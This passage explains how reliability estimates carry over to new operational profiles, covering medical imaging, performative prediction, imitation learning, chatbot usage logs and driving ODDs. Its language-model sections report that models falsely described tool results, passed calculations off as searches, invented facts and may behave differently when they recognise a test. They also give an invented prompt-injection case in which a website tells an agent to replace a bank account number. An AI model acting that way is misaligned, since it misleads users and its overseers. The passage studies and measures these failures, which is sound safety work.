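The mix of situations changes when, for example, an eye-screening programme starts inviting older patients, who have more cataracts. According to the National Academies, this hurts learned models in particular because training lowers the overall error rate partly by favouring common cases over rare ones. Errors therefore increase when rare cases become common. This often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital moves to a hospital with different patients, such as military veterans. Engineers can often detect such a change without labels by comparing new patients' ages or new images' brightness with the old data, but they will miss any change that doesn't show up in the images or records.

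Image capture changes when a clinic buys a new camera or scanner, so the same patients produce different images. This is the easiest change to isolate without labels. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) treats a new scanner model as a major change that requires a thorough new validation. It suggests running some slides through both the old and new systems and comparing the final outputs. The tissue is the same, so any disagreement beyond the scanner's normal variation comes from the new system. A pathologist still has to decide which output is right. Breast screening can't easily use this method, because a second mammogram means a second dose of radiation.

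The correct answer can also change while the images stay the same. Suppose a health service decides to refer patients with mild retinopathy, whom it previously only monitored. If 8 percent of photographs show mild disease and the model correctly referred none of them under the old rule, its error rate rises by 8 percentage points when the rule changes. No statistic based on inputs and outputs can detect this, because the model still gives the same output for the same photograph and the distribution of inputs and outputs is unchanged. Somebody has to label photographs under the new rule or tell the engineers that the rule has changed.

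These changes overlap when an image doesn't determine the diagnosis. If a faint shadow on a mammogram is cancer in 2 percent of older women and 0.5 percent of younger ones, a change in the patients' ages also changes how often "no cancer" is correct for that shadow.

### A mammography model in 2016 and 2023

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography model at 12 National Health Service sites in London. The model read 9,266 cases, but its results did not affect anyone's care.

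The model gives each case a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a recommendation to recall the woman for more tests. The team had set the thresholds using data from 2016. In 2023 these thresholds flagged far more women than intended, so after about two weeks the team changed them to flag fewer.

| Service and threshold | Recalled by the model | Recalled by the first human reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
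| Service 1, first threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, first threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Recall rates include correct recalls as well as errors, but most recalls in screening are false alarms. With the first thresholds, the model flagged about 11.9 percent of women across both services. Screening found cancer in only 0.79 percent of the women, so the model wrongly flagged roughly 11 percent of them or more. On mammograms from 2015 and 2016, it had wrongly flagged 5.9 percent of women without a screen-detected cancer. The false-alarm rate seems to have about doubled, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers five services instead of two.

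The model's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. Since the AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even if twice as many scores end up above the threshold. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the extra recalls to a distribution shift between 2016 and 2023. In their older data, the model recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer scanner and 6.3 percent of those imaged on its older one. The difference by attendance history was much smaller, with the model recalling 7.1 percent of first-time attenders and, by subtraction, about 6.4 percent of the others. A switch to newer scanners could therefore explain most of the increase, while a rise in first-time attenders could explain little of it. This is only a guess, because the two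 scanners imaged different women and the thresholds in the two studies may have differed.

The team could spot the shift quickly because it could calculate the recall rate without labels. Checking whether the new thresholds were safe did require labels, since flagging fewer women risks missing cancers. Screening found 73 cancers in roughly six weeks, or about 12 a week. One more missed cancer would lower a week's sensitivity by about 8 percentage points, so it would take months to notice a modest decline.

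### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals often monitor less closely than this. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), monitoring of radiology models frequently relies on informal feedback, incident reports and occasional audits, and often needs somebody to establish the correct diagnosis.

If a radiologist reads every image, each disagreement with the model is a warning that takes no extra reading to get. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that these warnings disappear when a model reports normal X-rays on its own, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of them. By the 3/n rule, showing that at most one in 1,000 of the model's "normal" reports is wrong takes about 3,000 re-reads that find no mistake. At 300 re-reads a month, that takes ten months, and the hospital's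 scanner or patients may well have changed by then.

Model performance often, but not always, declines over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found a decline in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but warns against treating this figure as a forecast for pathology models. It advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance, and to look for the cause of a decline before retraining. Looking for the cause first seems right, because if the cause is a dirty lens, retraining would fit the model to dirty images, and cleaning the lens would then cause another shift.

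### How far a test result carries over

Suppose a team tested a model under profile Q, and users generate profile P. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that the two profiles give to any set of inputs. One such set, A, contains every input that the model gets wrong. Its probability under each profile is the failure probability, so λ_P = P(A) and λ_Q = Q(A). The difference for this set can't exceed the largest difference for any set, and therefore

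|λ_P − λ_Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If 1 percent of the probability moves, a model with λ = 0.001 under the tested profile could reach λ = 0.011. This worst case occurs when all of that 1 percent moves from inputs the model gets right to inputs it gets wrong.

More testing under Q hardly helps. After n tests without a failure, the bound under P is 3/n + TV(P, Q). If TV(P, Q) is 0.01, the bound is 0.011 after 3,000 tests and 0.0101 after 30,000. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 inputs from this bound, a team would have to know the profile to better than one part in 10,000.

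The bound requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it holds for both learned models and conventional programs. But it assumes that the correct answers stay the same. If the rule for referring patients changes, the set A changes too, and λ can rise even when TV is zero.

The bound can also be very loose. Between the two invented eye clinics, 35 percent of the probability moves from clear images to dim ones, so TV is 0.35. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 2.9 + 35 = 37.9 percent at clinic B, where the true rate is 9.2 percent. A team can tighten the bound if it knows that every input's failure probability lies between m and M. The difference in error rates is then at most (M − m) × TV, which for the clinics equals the true difference of 6.3 percentage points.

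Measuring TV is harder. For a short list of operations, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. That formula doesn't work on samples of photographs, because two samples will have no photograph in common even if they come from the same clinic. A team can instead train a classifier to tell old images from new ones and test it on images held back from training. If it labels 30 percent of the new images and 10 percent of the old ones as new, TV is at least 0.20, apart from sampling error. But the bound needs an upper limit on TV, and this is a lower one, so the classifier can show that the profile has changed but can't rule out a change. And if a new camera leaves a harmless mark on every photograph, TV is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

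### Rescaling a bound by the code that runs

Conventional software allows tighter claims, because testers can see which code each input runs. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), starts with the faults that survive testing. If a fault causes a failure with probability r per test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is r(1 − r)ᵀ. A large fault would probably have shown up already, and a small one rarely causes trouble. The worst value lies in between, at r = 1/(T + 1), where the product is less than 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. For N faults, the failure probability after T tests is therefore less than

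N / (eT)

provided that developers fix each fault as soon as it shows up and that no fix affects the other faults. With 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.00044.

To adapt this to a new profile, Bishop counts how often each block of code runs. If block j runs cⱼ times per test and cⱼ′ times per request in operation, he multiplies the bound for a fault in that block by cⱼ′/cⱼ. Nobody knows which blocks contain the faults, so he assumes that each line is equally likely to contain one. The average scale factor is then

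S = Σ (Lⱼ / L) × (cⱼ′ / cⱼ)

where Lⱼ is the number of lines in block j and L is the number in the whole program.

His simplest example has three blocks of ten lines. The first always runs, and the other two are branches, only one of which runs each time. If testers use the branches equally and users split 99 to 1, S = (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3 = 1, so the bound stays the same. If testers split 99 to 1 and users split evenly, S = (1 + 0.505 + 50)/3 = 17.2. Nearly all of the increase comes from the branch that the tests rarely ran.

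Bishop also tried the method on a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. When test inputs came mostly from the middle of their range and operational inputs mostly from the edges, S was 346, which would raise the bound from 0.00044 to 0.15. When test inputs were spread evenly, S was at most 1.21 for either of the other two distributions. He then measured how often each of 12 known faults caused failures and calculated the effect of changing the profile. Moving from the middle-heavy inputs to the even ones raised the failure probability steeply, but not above the rescaled bound.

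A typical image classifier runs the same code for every photograph, so S is always 1 and the method would predict no difference between the two eye clinics. Bishop concedes that a fault's failure rate can change even if its code runs no more or less often, because the values that trigger it may become more common. He could assume that this doesn't happen in conventional software, but in a learned model it is usually how a change of profile raises the failure rate. The assumption about fixes also fails, because retraining adjusts parameters that all images share, and correcting one mistake can introduce others.

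### Putting uncertainty on the profile

Another approach is to treat the shares in the profile as estimates and carry their uncertainty through to the reliability figure. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) does this for web services. It divides the possible requests into partitions, which serve as the operations. A Dirichlet distribution describes which sets of shares are plausible, and a beta distribution describes each partition's plausible failure probabilities. To update both, the tester only has to add new counts of requests and failures to the old ones.

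In one of their examples, a service receives 4,000 requests in five partitions and fails five times. The first partition is the worst, with two failures in 300 requests. If the tester initially considers every failure probability equally likely, that partition's expected failure probability is (2 + 1)/(300 + 2), or about 0.0099. The expected failure probability for the whole service is 0.0026 if the partition makes up 10 percent of use, and 0.0052 if it swaps shares with a more reliable partition and makes up 40 percent.

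Old counts become misleading when the profile keeps changing, so Pietrantuono and colleagues keep several estimates based on different lengths of history and use the one that best predicted the latest requests. They tested this on five language-processing services. After a moderate change of profile, the estimate from testing was off by 0.048 on average, compared with 0.005 for their method. After a larger change, the errors were 0.084 and 0.019.

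These results provide little information about wrong answers from a model, because the experiment used the server's status codes to identify failures. A language detector that mistook Portuguese for Spanish would have passed as long as the server returned a success code.

A learned model also violates two of the method's assumptions. The first is that a change of profile alters only the shares of the partitions, not the mix of inputs inside each one. But clinics A and B differ only within the single partition "grade this photograph", so the Dirichlet distribution has no uncertainty to describe.

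The second assumption is that evidence about one partition gives no information about the others. But a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a reliance on, say, image brightness can cause errors in every partition at once. Suppose five partitions are equally common and their failure probabilities are equally uncertain. If the uncertainties are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the overall failure probability is 1/√5 of that for a single partition. If the failure probabilities rise and fall together, the overall standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as in the independent case. The expected failure probability is the same in both cases, but a very high one is more likely when the partitions are dependent. Pietrantuono and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the method could include such dependence if testers knew how strong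 it was.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A system's output can also change its inputs. The Thai nurses retook photographs that the software had rejected, so its output for one photograph affected the next one it received.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies models whose predictions influence what they predict. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Changing θ therefore changes both the model and the profile it has to perform on. A new model's profile does not exist until launch, so before then the bank can test the model only on customers whose behaviour its old policy has shaped.

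The following figures are invented, but they follow the formula in one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples. In one group of applicants, 70 percent would default if the bank made no predictions. The bank trains a model that predicts 70 percent and raises its interest rates in response, and 74 percent default. It retrains the model to predict 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 75 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting model performatively stable. It is the best model for the data that its own use generates, so retraining produces the same model.

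A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. In this example, predicting 83 percent would lower the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, even though only 77 percent of applicants would then default. The higher prediction causes more applicants to default, which makes the group's outcomes easier to predict. A bank that judged the model by its error alone would therefore prefer the version that causes more defaults.

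Retraining reaches a stable point if people react weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues express this with three quantities. ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. β limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges if

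ε < γ/β

In the bank example, each round multiplies the gap by 0.2, so it shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2.

If people react strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can go on forever without making the model accurate. Suppose a navigation app predicts whether a bridge will be jammed. Drivers avoid the bridge when the app predicts a jam, so traffic flows, but they all take it when the app predicts a clear road, and it jams. A model retrained each night on that day's traffic would be wrong every day.

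Perdomo and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people adjusted these features only a little, but not when they adjusted them a lot. A variant that took one small training step per round also settled when the adjustments were small, even though none of the settings met the paper's condition for it. So the paper's conditions are probably stricter than many problems need.

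Two limits matter more in practice. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward everywhere, and deep neural networks generally don't have one. Without it, retraining can swing back and forth even if people react very weakly to the model. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, so it doesn't cover outside changes such as a recession. If those conditions hold and the model settles, the bank can measure the model's failure probability from a random sample of its own log, but only after launch.

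### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar inputs

A controller that steers a car changes its own inputs within seconds. If it steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from an off-centre position. Engineers often train such controllers to imitate recordings of an expert driver. The expert rarely drifts, so the recordings contain few images taken from that position.

Let λ be the probability that the controller makes a mistake on an input from the expert's own drives. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and the controller gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at step t of a drive with T steps then costs T − t + 1 mistakes in total. Adding up the possible starting points gives an expected total of at most

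λ [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = λT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010, with T²λ as the limit on the extra cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show quadratic growth.

Suppose λ = 0.0001 and the system makes five steering decisions a second. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 on a 20-second drive, which has 100 steps. On a drive ten times as long it is 48, almost a hundred times as many. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. A tester who measured λ perfectly on the expert's recordings could therefore underestimate the mistakes on the longer drive by a factor of several hundred.

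Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. They trained a controller on a person's laps, and adding more laps did not make the kart fall off less often. The laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the trained controller often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

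Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learned controller drive while the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the controller reaches. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the controller and repeat. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The method works because it collects data from the controller's own profile, which only exists once the controller is driving. In a game the controller's mistakes do no harm, but for a real car the early rounds would need a safety driver or a simulator.

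The extra cost also grows much more slowly if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the controller makes mistakes at rate λ on its own drives, and an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the extra cost to u. The total extra cost is then at most uTλ, which grows only in proportion to T. The value of u may be small for a car that drifts within its lane, but it is not small for a kart on a floating track.

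Each software update gives a controller a new operational profile, even if the controller drives well on its current one. A team can bound the difference by running the new version on logs of the old version's drives and counting how often it would have chosen differently. If it differs on a share b of the steps, and each drive has T steps, the two versions take different paths on at most a share Tb of drives, assuming that both meet the same traffic and weather. Ross and colleagues use a similar argument in their proofs. By the total variation bound, the probability of a failed drive then changes by at most Tb. This method requires no labels, but the bound grows quickly. An update that changes one decision in 10,000 could send up to 10 percent of 1,000-step drives down a different path, and the old logs don't show how those drives would end.

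## Language models and agents, where usage logs exist

A chatbot seems much better suited to an operational profile than a camera or a car. Most of its input is text that users type, and the provider stores that text, so nobody has to infer conditions such as a dim room or a small pupil from an image file. The records are also plentiful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent the consumer versions of ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025.

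### Turning conversations into a profile

A telephone system's log can record each operation by name, but a chat log contains only text, so each conversation has to be classified by the kind of request it contains. Anthropic and OpenAI use language models for this because staff can't read millions of private conversations.

Anthropic's system builds its categories from the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Clio*:

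1. A language model summarises what the user asked for in each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then groups neighbouring summaries into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. A language model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description.
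4. The system groups the clusters into broader categories, which gives analysts a tree to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The largest broad category, web and mobile app development, made up more than 10 percent of them.

To protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A language model then checks the descriptions of the remaining clusters and removes any cluster that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no such clusters in the final output.

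To check the sorting, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories. Clio put 94 percent in the right category, where random guessing would get 5 percent. On a second artificial set about harmful topics, it got 84 percent right. That accuracy is enough to measure a category that makes up 10 percent of use, but not a very small one. If the misplaced 6 percent spread evenly over the other 19 categories, each would gain misplaced conversations equal to about 0.3 percent of the total. A category with a true share of 0.1 percent would then appear to have about 0.4 percent.

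OpenAI's study used a fixed list of categories instead. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal information, and a language model assigned the message to one of 24 categories. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own. Nobody on the team read any of the messages. The team then combined the 24 categories into broader topics:

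| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 7% | 11% |

Chatterji and colleagues checked the model against human annotators on 149 public conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For topics, the model scored 0.56 against the annotators' most common answer, while pairs of annotators scored 0.47 on average. The model therefore sorts messages about as well as people do, but people often disagree about a message's topic, a problem Musa's testers did not have with fax calls.

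### What a list of topics leaves out

Computer programming made up 4.2 percent of the ChatGPT messages, a category that includes both a student asking what a loop does and an engineer changing a company's payroll software. The likelihood and consequences of a mistake differ greatly between the two, so "coding help" covers varied cases, just as "grade this photograph" does. Finer clusters reduce this variation, but Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation blend into one another, so the categories depend partly on how many clusters the analyst asks for.

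Harm may not be visible in a single conversation. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. A tester who randomly sampled one of these conversations and graded the answer would have passed it.

The log also doesn't record which answers were wrong. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. The model's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of only 0.14, compared with 0.20 between the annotators themselves. OpenAI has AI judges search old conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, then look for misbehaviour that might explain the change. This can find failures, but it can't count them, because a user who receives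 a convincing wrong answer has no reason to be unhappy.

Clio's privacy filter removes rare uses from the published profile. In a sample of one million conversations, it would delete anything as rare as Fone Follower's recovery from a hardware failure. It would also delete every type that occurred only once, so nobody could make a Good–Turing estimate from the rest. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size limit and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues don't consider Clio useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

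Both profiles describe particular products and leave out business customers and software that calls the model directly. The ChatGPT study also leaves out people under 18, deleted conversations and users who opted out of model training. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2 percent for programming with an earlier Anthropic study, in which programming made up 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations. The denominators differ, but a profile of one chatbot would clearly be a poor guide to how people use the other.

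The profile of a single chatbot also changes quickly. The total variation distance between the two years in the table is about 0.19, and changes within a topic can only add to it. A failure rate measured on the 2024 messages therefore does not tightly limit the rate a year later.

Some of these changes were responses to the product. OpenAI launched a new image generator in March 2025, and multimedia messages rose sharply the next month, then settled above their old level. As with the bank's interest rates, the new profile didn't exist until after the launch. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 to 73 percent of the total, mainly because existing users changed what they asked. Technical help may have fallen because programmers moved to coding tools that the study didn't cover.

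### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid the need for topics by testing a new model on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with successive versions of GPT-5 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

The team picked random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after the user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another language model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the team graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. In total, it used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

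These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
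| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for false claims about tools was almost exactly right, even though the rate had tripled. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as if it had done a search. The team forecast that the rate would fall steeply, but the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

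Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had previously caused misbehaviour. They looked at 13 cases across three releases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Both tests use real conversations, so replay's advantage probably comes from sampling them in proportion to use, as Musa recommended.

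Replay had less success against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. That forecast scored better on 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and slightly better on average. Replay was more useful when rates changed, coming closer on 8 of the 11 that moved by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay forecasts weren't purely pre-release predictions, because the team improved its method and revised them after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

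To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. These conversations match real use, so any difference from the observed rate comes from the replay setup, such as a tool that works differently. The team compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of using an old log. Most of the largest errors came from the replay setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

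A log a few months old was a fairly good profile for the next version of ChatGPT, and the harder problem was reproducing everything around the text. But successive versions of GPT-5 were similar products with similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy when a model gains major new abilities.

A much older log was still somewhat useful. OpenAI notes that outside researchers generally can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

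A language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and may then behave differently, a problem Musa's testers never had with telephone switches. Replay helps with this. When the team had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 99 to 100 percent of the traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.1 percent of the replays and 5.4 percent of real conversations.

Conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that isn't on the list. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds and found none. It assumed that the search would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would occur 20 times on average in this sample. It has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing any of ten such kinds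 is at most 5 percent. The search therefore rules out new kinds more common than this, provided it does catch everything that occurs ten times. The only evidence that it does is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which a search of replayed conversations would have caught before release.

At 2.6 billion messages a day, one in 35,000 is about 75,000 messages a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still happen often at that scale, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

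### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small sample of queries to the worst query in a much larger deployment. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on most tries and dangerous instructions on a few. The chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability, p. Researchers can often calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to words, even for a query that has never produced the behaviour in a test. A test without failures therefore provides more information than under the 3/n rule, which only counts failures.

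The method first gives each query a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Among n queries, the worst should score about as high as the top 1/n of all queries. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n and solving gives

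ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints log n − b in this step, which looks like a slip.) The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, calculates ψ for the larger n and converts it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

If p = 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in a thousand, so k halves from 6 to 3. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then k = 1.5, or a p of about 3 percent, and for 100,000 it is k = 0.75, or about 18 percent.

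To test this, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the team then forecast the highest probability p that any query would produce a bad output, the share of queries with a p above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output, which is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a bad output. With 100,000 queries that each have a p of one in 100,000, it is 63 percent.

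The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method assumes that all the scores, not just the highest, follow a bell curve.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

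The average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for most of the average. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted with 75 percent accuracy whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

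All of these forecasts assume that the sample and the deployment have the same distribution of queries. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. The results therefore show how well the method works when the number of queries grows, but not when their distribution changes.

Suppose one deployment query in 50,000 uses a new trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of missing the trick. If it does, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the example above would still be 18 percent. But 100,000 real queries have an 86 percent chance of including the trick, and its presence would raise the worst p to at least 50 percent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They suggest updating the forecasts after release with the queries that arrive.

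### Inputs that agents gather for themselves

An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs programs, opens web pages and edits files, and each result becomes part of its next input. Let u be the user's request, aₜ the agent's action at step t and zₜ the result. The probability of a whole run is

P(u) × Π P(aₜ | everything so far) × P(zₜ | everything so far, including aₜ)

with the product over all steps. A profile of what users type describes only P(u). The probabilities of the actions depend on the model, and those of the results depend on whatever web pages, files and services the actions reach.

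In an invented example, two companies each ask an agent 1,000 times a day to update a supplier's details. The first company keeps the details in one spreadsheet. At the second, the agent has to read suppliers' websites, one of which contains an attacker's hidden instruction to replace a bank account number. The two companies' requests are identical, like the calls from the two eye clinics, but the second company's agent fails because of text that perhaps nobody at the company has ever seen.

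A provider can log the tool results too, but they depend on what the old agent chose to look at. Agents often make hundreds of tool calls in a run. If a new model chooses differently on 1 percent of its calls, about 87 percent of runs with 200 calls will depart from the recorded path. After that, the log doesn't contain the results the new model would have received.

If the unreleased agent were tested on live systems, it would get real tool results, but it could also delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the results. To make these realistic, they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

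The simulator was tested on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and picked the one it judged to be real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when the simulator had all of them, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

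This is a promising result, but the judge and the simulator were the same model, so the judge might not detect unrealistic details that GPT-5.4 tends to produce. The runs also came only from cases where OpenAI had the complete code, which may be easier to simulate than a day of browsing. The paper forecasts misbehaviour by GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but doesn't compare the forecasts with what happened after release. Read-only access lets the simulator use web pages that exist on the day of the test, but not pages that attackers write later.

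## What operational design domains and scenario catalogues record

A company seeking approval for a driverless car has no log of real use to replay before launch, unlike the developer of a chatbot already in use. Regulators usually ask where the car is meant to drive and how it copes with a set of test scenarios, rather than asking for an operational profile. Engineers have standard ways of recording both. These records contain parts of an operational profile, but often not how frequently each condition or scenario occurs.

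### A list of permitted conditions

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions that a system's developer designed it to handle. These can include geography, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The developer sets the ODD's boundary based on what it knows about the system's limits. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a car that drives itself only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

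A standard published by ISO (2023), ISO 34503, turns such a sentence into a structured list. It arranges conditions in a hierarchy that covers roads, weather, dust and smoke, light, connectivity and other traffic. The developer then includes a condition, excludes it or allows it only in certain circumstances. An entry for the motorway car might look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Status |
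| --- | --- |
| Motorway with controlled access | Included |
| Traffic moving at up to 60 km/h | Included |
| Rain of up to 2.5 mm per hour | Included |
| Darkness | Only where the road has working lights |
| Roadworks | Excluded |
| Snowfall | Excluded |

The entry has no column for how often each condition occurs. Suppose the car fails once per 10,000 hours on dry roads and ten times per 10,000 hours in light rain. If light rain falls during 5 percent of driving hours in one city and 35 percent in another, and roads are otherwise dry, the failure rates are 1.45 and 4.15 per 10,000 hours, even though the ODD is the same. In the notation of the earlier formulas, the ODD shows where q(x) may be above zero but not how large it is. The ODD and the two test results therefore support only a worst-case forecast of ten failures per 10,000 hours.

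Unlike a profile, an ODD can still restrict the conditions in which a system is used. If the developer excludes snow, snow's share of use falls to zero, provided that the car never drives in it. The factory hood did the same for changes in the light.

An operational design domain (ODD) also describes the conditions a car is designed for, whereas a forecast depends on where people actually use it. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) call the conditions a car actually meets the "target operational domain". They leave measuring how much of that domain an ODD covers to future research. The *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives developers more examples and explains the grammar of an ODD description.

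### A proposal to add frequencies

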